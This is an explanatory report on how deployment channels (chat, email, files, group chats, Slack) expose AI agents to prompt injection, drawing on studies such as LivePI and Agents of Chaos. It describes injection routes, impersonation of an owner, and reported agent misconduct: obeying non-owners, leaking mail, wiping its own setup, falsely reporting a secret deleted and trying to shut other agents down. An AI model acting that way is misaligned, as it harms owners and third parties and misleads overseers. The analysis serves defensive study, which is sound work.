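# How the deployment channel shapes an AI system's exposure to injected instructions

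## How outside text reaches an AI system and becomes an instruction

Prompt injection is text that gets an AI model to follow instructions its user or operator did not give. Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to summarise her inbox. In one message, a stranger has written a request for the assistant to find last month's invoices and forward them to an outside address. The assistant has to process that request to summarise the message. It can safely report the request in its summary, but if it forwards the invoices, the stranger has used the woman's access to her mail without logging in.

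Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives much the same example in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (a system card is the safety report that accompanies a model). *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the human recipient and any AI assistant handling the mail. This shows that attackers are trying the technique, but not how often they succeed.

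### What the model receives

The software around a language model opens the inbox and then assembles the *context*, which is all the text and images the model is given when it produces its next output. For the inbox request, the context would typically hold the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the woman's request, a description of the available tools, the twenty-one messages as the mail program returned them, and whatever the model has already written. The software joins all this into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that models process. In OpenAI's Harmony library, for example, the programmer gives each message a role, such as system, developer or user, and a single function call turns the whole conversation into one sequence of tokens.

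Each piece of text in that run is wrapped in a *role label*, a tag that records where the piece came from. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how developers intend the labels to work. System text should outrank user text. The assistant label marks the model's own earlier output, which the model should trust and continue. The tool label marks outside content, which the model should use as information but never obey. The stranger's email arrives under the tool label, so in principle the assistant has enough information to leave the invoices alone.

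But a label is only more input, and although developers train models to give it weight, training doesn't guarantee that they will. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the problem with an older attack. In SQL injection, someone types database commands into a web form, and careless software passes them to the database as part of a query. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which keeps the command and the typed entry apart so that the database engine never interprets the entry as a command. They can't apply that fix to a language model, because it only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. David C instead describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that a less privileged outsider can trick into using its privileges. On that view, it makes sense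 to limit what a system can do if it is fooled.

Researchers broadly agree that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful engineering but "do not create a hard security boundary", as *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) puts it. They are less settled on whether this limitation is permanent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats separating instructions from data as an open research problem that may be unsolvable, and classes most current methods as best-effort heuristics. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of injection is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same vector space without enforcing a separation between them. The proof does not cover architectures that enforce such a separation, and it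 does not rule out systems that fail very rarely.

Ye and colleagues found that the style of a text outweighed its label in models' internal activations. They trained simple classifiers on the activations produced by identical web text under different labels, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. When they ran the classifiers on text whose style clashed with its label, tool output that sounded like a user registered mostly as user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that can act through tools) leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. The stranger's email may therefore only have to sound like the owner, without forging a label.

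### Direct and indirect injection

The earliest injections were *direct*, meaning that the attacker was the user, typing into the model's own interface. According to McHugh's *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026), his team at the security company Preamble disclosed the weakness to OpenAI in May 2022, and the programmer Simon Willison named it "prompt injection" that September.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave an early account of *indirect* injection, in which the attacker does not interact with the system directly but leaves text in content that the model will process on someone else's behalf. The paper demonstrated this on Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4, and on code-completion tools. Those products are now outdated, but the routes it listed still apply. An attacker can put text on a web page or in a code repository and wait for a model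 to retrieve it, or can send it, for instance by email. Users can also introduce the text themselves by copying a snippet from the attacker's page and pasting it into a chat.

The pasted snippet is hard to classify because it enters through the chat box, just as a direct injection would. McHugh's component model of prompt injection handles this by separating delivery from channel, which people often confuse. Of the model's seven components, five describe the text itself and two describe its surroundings, including delivery. Delivery is direct if the attacker is the user and indirect if the attacker planted the text in something the system consumes. The channel is a separate field for the medium of entry, such as chat, email, web, tool output or messages between agents. The pasted snippet is therefore an indirect injection that arrives through the chat channel.

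McHugh also gives persistence its own field. Two emails can both count as indirect delivery, but one might affect only a single summary while the other might get a note written into the assistant's memory and take effect a week later. The remaining component of the surroundings is the *exit path*, the route by which results get back to the attacker. This can be any way data can leave the system, such as a sent message, a loaded image or a clicked link. McHugh's scheme is a vocabulary for describing attacks, and he leaves which combinations succeed most often to future work.

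### Four questions to ask of a channel

To judge how much trouble to expect from an injection, a defender needs to know more than that it is indirect. It helps to ask who can put text into the channel, what label the text carries when it reaches the model, what the system can then do, and whether anyone would notice. The first and third questions correspond to a distinction in OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), where an attacker needs both a "source", a way to influence the system, and a "sink", a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. OpenAI also has a rule relevant to the fourth question, that risky actions and transmissions of sensitive information should not happen silently.

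Only the user can write to a chatbot without tools, so a stranger's words reach it only when the user pastes them. The pasted words then carry the same user label as the request around them, which gives them more authority than a stranger's words would otherwise have. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, measured how well models keep pasted and typed words apart. They asked 20 models to edit a pasted text and added a casual remark on the line below it. The models worked the remark into the edited text in 7.7% to 66.7% of cases, depending on the model. An extra blank line did not help, but explicit markers around the pasted part significantly lowered the rate in 19 of the 20 models, in Claude Opus 4.8 from 19% to 2%. These are not injection rates, because no attacker took part and the models made the opposite error, treating the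 user's words as part of the document. Both errors, however, involve the same missing boundary between pasted and typed text.

A chatbot can act on an injected instruction only through its answer. It might slant a summary or include a bad link, but a person has to read the answer and act on it before anything else happens. That person may not notice the problem. Panthi and colleagues remark that the faulty edits are easy to miss because they read fluently and complete the task.

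Anyone who has the address of an agent's mailbox can write to it. The text carries a less trusted label, that of a tool result, but the agent can search years of correspondence and send mail with the permissions of its *owner*, the person it acts for, who may be doing something else at the time. OpenAI describes an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that posed as routine office business and asked for an employee's details to be submitted to an outside address. In testing, it worked 50% of the time when the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails. That figure comes from one message and one user request. OpenAI adds that most attacks of this type it knows of fail because the model refuses, and that when the model does not refuse, a separate check either shows the user the information about to be sent or blocks it.

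The browser company Brave tested two products that differ widely on the last two questions. Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* reports that Cotypist, an autocomplete tool that runs entirely on the user's own computer, followed instructions in a local document and suggested wrong words and even login details. The user still had to press a key to accept each suggestion. Mozilla's Tabstack, a cloud service that browses on behalf of agents, was asked to summarise a page but instead entered the conversation history into a form on a site the testers controlled and submitted it without asking anyone. Mozilla has since fixed the flaw. Running the model locally did not protect Cotypist from the injection, but the harm was smaller because the tool could only suggest text.

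### Counting successful attacks

Most of the evidence about channels is reported as an *attack success rate*, a term for at least three different quantities. The rate *per attempt* is the share of all attack attempts that achieved the attacker's goal. The rate *per scenario* is the share of test scenarios (one task, one environment, one goal) in which at least one attempt succeeded. The rate *after k attempts* is the probability that an attacker allowed k attempts succeeds at least once. These rates can differ widely for the same system. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that indirect injections rarely succeeded against the model, but that in most scenarios a persistent automated search could still find one that worked.

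If every attempt is independent and has the same chance p of success, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose each attempt to inject an instruction into a system has a probability p = 1% of succeeding. After 200 independent attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%, and an attacker can easily send 200 emails. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, but warn that it may not hold for adaptive attacks, in which the attacker learns from each response, or for requests that differ in difficulty.

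An average success rate can be badly misleading when scenarios differ in difficulty. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on 14 computer-use scenarios, in which the model operates a graphical interface, with 200 attempts at each. With extended thinking and without added safeguards, 0.54% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt independently had that same chance, the attacker would have a 66% chance of breaking each scenario at least once and would be expected to break about nine. The attacker broke only one. All 15 successes out of 2,800 attempts therefore came from that scenario, where the success rate was 7.5%.

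The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for an older model that show a weaker version of the same effect. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. The formula would predict about 38% within ten and 99% within 100. As long as attempts within a scenario are independent, the formula's error is always an overestimate, because a few easy scenarios account for most of the successes and further attempts against the hard ones add little. If an attacker learns between attempts, they are no longer independent, and the formula can be too high or too low.

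A sounder method works from the recorded attempts. If c of the n attempts on a scenario succeeded, the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the record include a success is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. One computes this for each scenario and then averages. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, uses this estimate and counts a multi-step adaptive attack as a single trial with its own budget. It also keeps apart two kinds of average. Suppose one scenario had 10 successes in 100 attempts and another had none in 10. Pooling the attempts gives 9.1%; averaging the two scenarios gives 5%.

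Attack success rates also depend on which attacks are counted. When Anthropic reported on the browser defences of Claude Opus 4.5, it allowed an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment but calculated the rate as a share of the attacks the model encountered, so an attack on a page the agent never opened would not count as a failed attack. Results also vary with how success is judged. Nguyen and colleagues scored one family of jailbreaks (attempts by users to obtain forbidden answers) at 96.0% with a keyword check and 2.7% with a language model as evaluator. This is less of a problem for injection tests when a program can check whether a file was uploaded or an email sent.

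An email-reading assistant withstood 6,000 injection attempts, but Willison (2026) wrote on his blog that this doesn't guarantee later attempts will fail, and he still advised against deploying a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage. Even if the 6,000 attempts had been independent and equally good, a true success rate of up to about 0.05% would be compatible with zero successes at the usual 95% confidence level.

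All of these difficulties also affect comparisons between channels. Without added safeguards, 0.54% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's computer-use test and 3.70% in its browser test. But the computer-use test used an automated attacker that made 200 attempts per scenario, while the browser test used attacks by professional red-teamers (people hired to break systems), with ten attempts each. The sevenfold gap may be due partly to the browser and partly to the attackers, and the two figures alone are not enough to separate these effects.

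## Role labels, identity and authority: whose words the system obeys

The same message from the same stranger can reach the same model with a different role label, depending on the channel's software. Developers train models to weigh instructions by these labels. This training helps, but it relies on the assumptions that the software labels each message correctly and that the label is enough to determine whose instructions count, and both can fail in a group chat.

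### Training models to rank instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach. It compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, because a line on a web page could carry as much weight as the developer's instructions. It proposed training models to rank system text above user text, and user text above tool text, and to follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it fits with the higher-ranked ones. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should speak Spanish if a customer asks, but should refuse an order to sell a car for a dollar.

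Wallace and colleagues taught the model to follow compatible instructions by splitting requests with several parts (a poem, in Spanish, twenty lines long) across the levels and training it to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. When instructions conflicted, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. For indirect injection, they treated every instruction found while browsing or using a tool as conflicting. They trained a second model to plant such instructions in search results, and trained the first to answer as though the instructions were absent.

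The fine-tuned model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, is long obsolete. Fine-tuning improved its defence against system prompt extraction by 63% and its resistance to jailbreaks, which were deliberately left out of the training data, by more than 30%. The fine-tuned model also ignored or refused some harmless requests.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, continued this work at OpenAI with four levels: system, developer, user and tool. They define the ranking as a procedure. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at level i. Then, working down from the system level,

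Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that overlap contains at least one response, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Each level can narrow the set of responses that the levels above it allow, and the model ignores any instruction that would leave no allowed response. Read literally, though, this rule does not stop every injection. The woman in the earlier example asked for a summary of her inbox and said nothing about forwarding invoices. A response that summarises the mail and also forwards the invoices satisfies both her request and the stranger's, so the rule allows it. A higher level has to forbid the forwarding, either with an explicit instruction or with a general policy against obeying instructions in tool output. Wallace and colleagues' blunter rule for browsing closes this gap, but it also makes the model ignore harmless instructions on web pages.

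Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini against an attacker model that tried out its messages on the current version, saw which ones worked and revised them within a fixed budget. A short program graded each answer, so no second model had to judge whether a rule had been broken. Robustness, the share of prompts on which the answer kept to the higher-ranked constraint, rose from an average of 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 benchmarks. Against people who adapted their attacks, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so nearly one attack in eight still succeeded. The trained model did slightly but measurably worse in ordinary chat, where its answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 66% of the time, down from 71%. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and reports that no published recipe had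 gone beyond three or four.

A better score does not show which of two reasons, distinguished by Ye and colleagues, explains a model's resistance. The model may register a passage as tool output, in which case the injection's wording should not matter, or it may recognise a familiar kind of attack, in which case an unfamiliar one can still succeed. Ye and colleagues think current defences rely mostly on recognising attacks. Guo and colleagues' gains carried over to attacks and tasks that they had kept out of training, so their model did more than memorise particular attacks, but this does not show that it tracks the label itself.

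Even a model that tracked labels perfectly would depend on the software to attach the right ones. In a footnote, Wallace and colleagues advised developers of summarising tools to put the task in the system message and the third-party text in the user message. This is sensible for a summariser without tools because it separates the task from the text. In an agent that takes its owner's orders under the user label, the same arrangement would give a stranger's text the owner's authority. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that agent software can make this mistake by itself when it rebuilds a context, and that the model then obeys the relabelled text even though it ranks the labels correctly.

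### One agent tested through seven channels

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) provides the fullest evidence on labels in a running system. It tests OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that connects a model of the owner's choice to chat apps, email, files and a command line. Many earlier benchmarks simulated the mailbox and the websites, but Zhao and colleagues ran OpenClaw on a rented server with a real browser, a Gmail account, accounts on WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. They also invented an owner for it, with bank statements, travel plans and work notes, and restored those files to the same state before each run.

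The seven channels were the three chat apps, email, a to-do list stored on the server, links to code repositories, and public Gists (short text or code pages hosted by GitHub). In each case an attacker pursued one of five goals:

- find wallet files and email the findings to an outsider
- switch off the firewall and automatic security updates
- download a script and run it
- send an outsider a summary of the owner's recent mail
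- transfer cryptocurrency

The 169 cases do not cover every combination. For email, the to-do list and Gists, Zhao and colleagues used ten ways of presenting the attack for each of the five goals (3 × 10 × 5 = 150 cases). For the three chat apps, they used only a message that addressed the agent and stated the goal (3 × 1 × 5 = 15 cases). For repositories, they hid harmful code in a software package for four of the goals (4 cases).

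An attack counted as successful if the planted content influenced the agent and the attacker's goal was reached. The researchers used GPT-5.3 to judge the record of each run and also checked for concrete effects such as sent mail, wallet transactions and changed firewall settings. The rates below are per case, with one attempt at each.

| Channel | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
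|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat (three apps) | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local document | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Repository links | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public Gist | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All cases | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

Claude Opus 4.6 has the lowest total, with 18 successful attacks in 169 cases (10.7%), but the success rate varied widely by channel. The attacks succeeded in all 15 group chat cases, 1 of 50 email cases, 2 of 4 repository cases and none of the other 100. Without the group chat cases, the overall rate would be 3 in 154, or 1.9%.

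The total is a weighted average, and the weights are simply the numbers of cases that the researchers chose to build. If channel c has n_c cases and a success rate r_c, then

total rate = Σ n_c r_c / Σ n_c.

Suppose Zhao and colleagues had also written ten presentations for each chat app, making 150 chat cases instead of 15, and all had succeeded. The total for Claude Opus 4.6 would then have been 153 in 304, or 50.3%, with no change in the model or in the danger of any channel. The mix of cases also affects comparisons between models. GLM-5 looks much weaker than Kimi K2.5 overall, at 27.8% against 16.6%, but the whole difference comes from the to-do list. On the other 119 cases, each model failed 22 times. An owner who never lets an agent work from shared files would therefore have no reason to prefer either model based on these figures.

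The rows below group chat also differ in what the owner asked the agent to do. In the email cases, the owner told it to check the five latest messages and reply. In the document cases, the owner told it to complete the items on the list in order, which gives the file some of the owner's authority, and an extra item at the end can pass for part of the job. That might help explain why three of the models did much worse on the document than on email. But the owner also told the agent to follow the setup steps in the Gist, and four of the five models resisted every attack there. Perhaps an unrelated task stands out more in a tutorial than in a to-do list. LivePI did not vary the owner's request, so this is a guess.

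Repository links are a different kind of attack. The harm came from code that ran when the agent loaded the package, so the model did not have to mistake any text for an instruction, and no role label could have helped. Zhao and colleagues warn that the four cases indicate severe failures but do not estimate how common they are.

### Why group chat failed every time

To explain the first row, Zhao and colleagues read OpenClaw's code. The software gave group messages the role "user", the same role it gave the owner's messages. It gave emails, files and web pages returned by tools the role "toolResult". A stranger's message therefore had the same rank as the owner's if it was sent in a group, but not if it was sent by email. The attacks worked even from an account that had never been paired with the agent and could not message it outside the group. Zhao and colleagues call the difference in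 roles "one principal proximate cause" of the chat failures.

The results suggest that the deployment mattered more than the model. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 50 attacks in the to-do list but failed all 15 in chat. Four other models with quite different records elsewhere failed the same 15. It is harder to say which part of the deployment was responsible, because the chat cases differed from the others in at least three more ways.

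One was access, because Zhao and colleagues left OpenClaw's group policy at "open", which allows any member of the group to give the agent a task. They describe this as the default, but OpenClaw's *Groups* page gives the default as "allowlist", which blocks group messages until the owner has approved the group or the sender. The paper and the page may describe different versions of the software. With an allowlist that left out the attacker, the software would have dropped all 15 messages before they reached the model, so the success rate would have been zero with the same model and labels.

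The chat attackers also addressed the agent directly. A message that names the agent and asks for something is an ordinary request that starts a new task, whereas an instruction buried in an email has to divert the agent from a task the owner has already set.

The wording also differed between channels. In chat, the attacker stated the goal directly. The other text channels carried the ten presentations, which the researchers had picked from a catalogue of 77 after pilot runs. Most of these wrapped the goal in a pretence, such as an invented approval or a fake notice from a trusted service. The pretences may have strengthened the attacks, or they may have weakened them, since developers train models to recognise such pretences and a plain request contains none. LivePI did not test plain requests by email or disguised ones by chat, so the direction of this effect is unknown.

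A cleaner test would send one plain request to the same group under the same open policy and change only the role that the software attaches to it. A second test would keep the role and move the request to another channel. Without these tests, the evidence supports only the modest claim that direct requests carrying the owner's label succeeded every time in an open group, and that the label is plausibly part of the reason. A direct request in a chat sounds exactly like one from a user, so given what Ye and colleagues found about style, there is little reason to expect that correcting the label would be enough.

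The 100% figure is also less precise than it looks. Even if the 15 cases were independent draws from a larger population of chat attacks, 15 successes would be compatible with a true rate as low as about 82%. The uncertainty is greater than that because the messages took much the same path through the software each time, which makes the cases closer to five repeated on three apps.

OpenClaw's developers might dispute that these cases are failures. The project's security documentation says that the software assumes a single trusted operator, and that if several untrusted people can message an agent with tools, the owner should treat them as sharing "the same delegated tool authority". The project usually closes reports of prompt injection that do not also show a way around an access rule or another documented boundary. On this view, the agent in the 15 cases took orders from people its owner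 had let in. Zhao and colleagues describe the same people as unverified participants, and someone who adds an assistant to a group chat probably does not intend to let every member spend from the wallet. Both sides agree on how the software behaves but disagree about what the owner authorised by opening the group, which the "user" label on a message does not show.

### Checking actions instead of labels

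Zhao and colleagues' defence leaves the role labels unchanged. Its first layer uses fixed rules, rather than a trained detector, to search incoming text for six families of suspicious patterns before the model reads it. These include claims of higher authority, requests to ignore earlier instructions and hidden content. The researchers describe the rules as lightweight, with much room for improvement.

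Most of the protection comes from the second layer, which examines each tool call the model proposes. It checks the tool, the arguments, the estimated cost, any warnings from the first layer and the session's history, then allows the call, holds it for a person to review, or blocks it. If several rules apply, it applies the strictest. Once a session has touched sensitive material, for example, a later call that could move data out needs review even if it would otherwise look harmless. The researchers added seven of their own rules to the general set, which cover wallets, firewall settings, email, sensitive documents, credentials, sharing with outsiders and system configuration.

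This defence reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.3-Codex from 27.2% to zero. In a test of 123 harmless tasks, it interrupted 1.0% of the agent's 899 tool calls, holding eight for review and blocking one.

The result shows that a check on actions can stop an attack even after the model has accepted a stranger's order, but it shows less about how well the defence would work elsewhere. The seven added rules closely match the five attack goals being tested, and the researchers say that the policy targets the attacks in LivePI and is not a general protection. They tested it with only one model and against attacks that did not adapt to it. A call held for review counted as an interception, so in practice some of the protection would depend on a person rejecting the call. The interruption rate was low partly because many of the harmless tasks used tools that the added rules did not cover,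 and the researchers expect more interruptions where an agent has access to more sensitive resources.

Zhao and colleagues list further limits that apply to the whole benchmark. They give no confidence intervals and did not repeat the runs to measure the effect of chance. The judging model came from the same family as one of the models under test. A server with test accounts, however realistic, cannot replace observing agents in different organisations over a long period.

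### Proving who is speaking

If the label does not distinguish the owner from anyone else in the group, the agent needs another way to identify who is speaking. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) observed what agents relied on when they had to work this out themselves. The team ran OpenClaw agents on isolated machines with email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and an unrestricted command line, and invited twenty AI researchers to interact with them and try to break them over two weeks. Some agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and others on Claude Opus 4.6. The paper presents case studies intended to show that certain failures can happen, not how often they do, and the team did not record every failed attempt.

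In one case, a researcher changed their Discord display name to match that of an agent's owner. In a channel where the agent had already been talking with the researcher, it detected that the underlying account number had not changed and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same name. With no earlier conversation there to compare against, the agent relied on the name and tone. It accepted orders to delete the files that held its memory and configuration, and to reassign administrative access. After the two weeks had ended, another researcher used the same kind of impersonation to get the agent to email its contacts a false and defamatory warning about a named person.

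Discord gives every account a permanent number, so the information that exposed the impostor in the first channel was also available in the second. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's number into the agent's standing instructions. They add that this helps only on platforms that have such a number, which some of the services an agent uses may lack. Having the software compare the numbers before the model sees the message would be safer still, since a message can get the model to ignore a number in its context.

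An attacker can also claim to be the owner without copying the owner's account. One researcher wrote to two agents from his own email address, saying that he was their real owner and that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord and email accounts. Both agents correctly refused to believe him. But they checked the story by asking the Discord account to confirm that the owner still controlled it, and took its answer as proof. An impostor would have given the same answer. The agents then reassured each other, although both were relying on that one account. They also rejected every other form of proof the researcher offered, so an owner who really had lost the account would have had no way to regain their trust.

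Both problems arose because the agents could judge whether a claim was plausible but had no independent way to check it. A person in this position might phone the owner or ask a colleague to look in on them, but the agents could reach their owner only through the accounts that were in doubt.

In a related class of attack, the injected text claims that the right person has already approved the action. Several of LivePI's ten presentations did this, for example with a fabricated trail of sign-offs or a claim that the owner had given approval earlier in the session. The paper reports results by channel, not by presentation, so it does not show how often these worked. In principle, invented approvals are easier to deal with than impersonation. A claim of approval in an email has no more authority than the email itself, and software can look for the approval in a record that outsiders cannot write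 to and disregard the claim if it finds none.

Agents can be good at spotting the crudest forgeries. When a researcher sent an agent text disguised as system commands and administrator tags, it refused in more than fourteen variations and remarked that "fake authority tags don't grant authority". Shapira and colleagues caution that the results might be worse with other wordings or other models. The tags also looked like an attack, whereas a message sent under the owner's borrowed display name in a new channel looks just like a message from the owner, so being suspicious of its wording won't help.

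### Deciding what a speaker can order

Security engineers separate *authentication*, which establishes who someone is, from *authorisation*, which decides what that person is allowed to do. A bank that has authenticated a customer still does not let them into other people's accounts. An agent needs both, since it can identify someone correctly and still misjudge what they are allowed to do.

Several failures in *Agents of Chaos* involved no deception about identity. Two agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 listed directories, created and transferred files and ran other commands for a researcher who was plainly not their owner, declining only requests that looked openly suspicious. An agent running on Kimi K2.5 gave a different researcher a list of 124 emails, mostly unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine. He had applied some pressure by complaining about an earlier mistake and saying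 that time was short. The agent had identified him as a non-owner but did not treat that as a reason to refuse.

The agents seem to have used a rough test of whether a request sounded harmful, rather than a rule about who could ask for what. A request can easily pass that test, by accident or by design. Another agent refused when a researcher asked for a social security number, but when he asked for the emails, it sent them unredacted, including one that contained the number and bank details. A rule that outsiders cannot read the owner's mail would have covered both requests without requiring the agent to notice what the messages contained.

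The test also gives inconsistent results. One researcher asked two agents running on the same model to move a file. One refused and the other complied. When the two later discussed the request, the cautious agent persuaded the other that it fitted a pattern of probing. Shapira and colleagues present this as a promising sign of agents making each other safer, and they may be right. But whether the owner's files were protected still depended on which agent the researcher asked.

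Shapira and colleagues trace these cases to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a coherent representation of whom the agent serves, whom it merely talks to, who else its actions affect, and what it owes to each of them. Without one, they say, agents tend to satisfy whoever is speaking most urgently, recently or coercively. They also argue that it is impossible to authenticate instructions reliably, because models process instructions and data alike as tokens. This is convincing for a model working alone but not for the whole system, because the chat service has usually authenticated the sender before the model receives the message. The outcome then depends on whether the software keeps the sender's identity and acts on it, or discards it and passes on a message marked only "user".

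The instruction hierarchy does not fill this gap, since it ranks kinds of message, not people. The four-level version has one level for users. If the software puts the owner's colleagues at that level, they rank equally with the owner. If it puts them at the tool level, where a strictly trained model follows no instructions, they cannot even ask the agent what time a meeting starts. Most owners would want something in between, where a colleague can ask the agent about the calendar but not tell it to send money. This requires a list of permissions for each person.

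OpenClaw offers a version of such a list. Its *Groups* page describes settings that restrict which tools the agent can use in a given group, with exceptions for particular senders, so that one member can have the agent run code while the others cannot. The software enforces these limits regardless of how the model interprets the conversation, but they are only as reliable as the authentication they depend on. OpenClaw lets the owner identify a sender by account number, telephone number or display name, the last of which fooled the agent in the private channel. The security documentation lists settings that allow matching by name, on Discord and several other services, as insecure or dangerous.

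Controlling who can give orders also leaves open whose words the model reads. OpenClaw treats these as separate matters. Its allowlists decide who can set the agent to work, but by default the software still passes along quoted replies, earlier messages in the thread and forwarded text from people who are not on the list. If an approved member replies to an outsider's message and asks the agent to deal with it, the outsider's words come along too. (How this plays out among many speakers, who can also interfere with one another's requests, is a subject for the section on group chats.)

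Someone other than the owner can gain authority over an agent without impersonating anyone. In another of Shapira and colleagues' cases, a researcher worked with an agent on a set of rules for running its Discord server. The agent stored a link to the rules in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the linked document. After the researcher changed the rules, the agent still treated them as its own. It tried to get other agents to shut down, removed people from the server, and sent the link to another agent without being asked. The owner had never approved the rules, and the agent had no way to detect the changes. Anyone who could edit the document could influence the agent, and checking the identity of the people in the chat would not have revealed who had that access.

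### Acting with the owner's permissions

These mistakes matter because the agent carries out an order with its user's permissions, whoever gave the order. Suppose the woman with the inbox has added her assistant to a chat with some colleagues, and one of them asks it for last month's invoices. The assistant signs in to her mailbox with her credentials, and the mail service confirms that it has permission to read her mail. The assistant then posts the invoices in the chat, which it also has permission to do. Every check passes because each one tests the woman's permissions and not those of the colleague who gave the order and receives the invoices.

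This is the simplest form of the "confusable deputy" from the previous section, and it requires neither a clever attack nor bad intent. The mail service would have denied the colleague access if they had tried to open the mailbox themselves. By asking the assistant, the colleague gains the woman's permissions without her password, and the service's records show only that her assistant read her mail.

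So the possible damage depends on what the owner has connected, and hardly at all on what the requester would normally be able to do. In LivePI the agent could spend from a wallet, change the firewall and read the mailbox, so all three were within reach of any group member. OpenClaw's documentation likewise warns that if an agent in a shared Slack workspace holds sensitive credentials or files, any permitted sender can potentially use it to extract them. It adds that giving each person a separate conversation and memory helps with privacy but does not limit what that person can make the agent do on the owner's machine. The documentation considers a shared team agent acceptable if the members trust one another and the agent has only business accounts. The arrangement becomes risky when the agent is also signed in to someone's personal mail or password manager.

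The owner can lose working systems and storage as well as private information. In one of Shapira and colleagues' cases, a researcher told an agent a secret by email and then asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting mail. After some back and forth, it wiped its own email setup instead, with the researcher's approval but not the owner's, and the owner had to reinstall it by hand. The agent reported the secret deleted, but the message was still on the mail provider's server. In another case, a researcher sent about ten messages with large attachments to an agent's mail server, until the server stopped working. At her request, the agent had also been keeping a growing file of their conversations on the owner's storage. It did not tell the owner about the messages or the file.

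Other people can be harmed too, because an owner's mailbox contains messages that others wrote in confidence. One of the emails an agent disclosed in these tests contained a personal secret about a researcher, who at least knew that she was dealing with AI agents. People who write to an ordinary mailbox may not know that an agent can read their messages, let alone who can give it orders.

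## Group chats with many speakers

In a group chat, several people give the agent work in the same conversation, which can go wrong in two ways. The agent can obey an *unauthorised order*, as when a colleague asks the woman's assistant for her invoices and gets them. One member's text can also *contaminate* work the agent does for someone else, who may never see that text. The 15 chat attacks by Zhao and colleagues, which all succeeded under the owner's role label, were unauthorised orders. Per-person permissions can stop such orders because the software can check who is asking. They do much less against contamination, because the person asking is entitled to the work and the problem is in another member's text.

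### What an agent in a shared room reads and does

Claude Tag, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is an agent for the workplace chat service Slack. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works*, a member starts a session by typing the agent's name and a task in a channel, Slack's term for a chat room within a company's workspace. The agent works in that message's thread, and anyone in the channel can redirect it by replying there, without naming it again.

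The agent can also start work unprompted. Until August 2026, a small classifier read each new message in isolation and decided whether the agent should act. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) describes the replacement, in which the model reads all the room's messages and chooses whether to reply, open a thread, add to work in progress or stay silent. In Anthropic's example, one engineer posts a theory about a bug and another posts evidence. Neither asks for anything, but the agent opens a thread and investigates. Any member can switch automatic replies off. While they are on, a message can set the agent working without looking like a request, so whether the agent acts depends less on a fixed rule and more on the model's judgement.

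Even with automatic replies off, the agent reads more than the messages that name it. When someone names it partway through a thread, it receives up to 50 messages from the start of the thread. In a longer thread, this can leave out the latest messages, so the agent may see an early instruction but miss a later correction. It can also search the workspace's public rooms by keyword, including rooms it has not joined, which brings in text from people outside the conversation. By default, OpenClaw's WhatsApp software similarly saves up to 50 of a group's messages that did not trigger the agent and passes them along with the next one that does.

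Some text lasts beyond the thread. Claude Tag saves what it learns in public rooms to a memory that the whole workspace shares, while each private room has its own memory. A member can also give the agent standing instructions for a room, which Anthropic says apply to everyone's threads there. This helps a team that wants all its reports in one format, but it also means the agent cannot refuse every attempt by one member to affect another's work.

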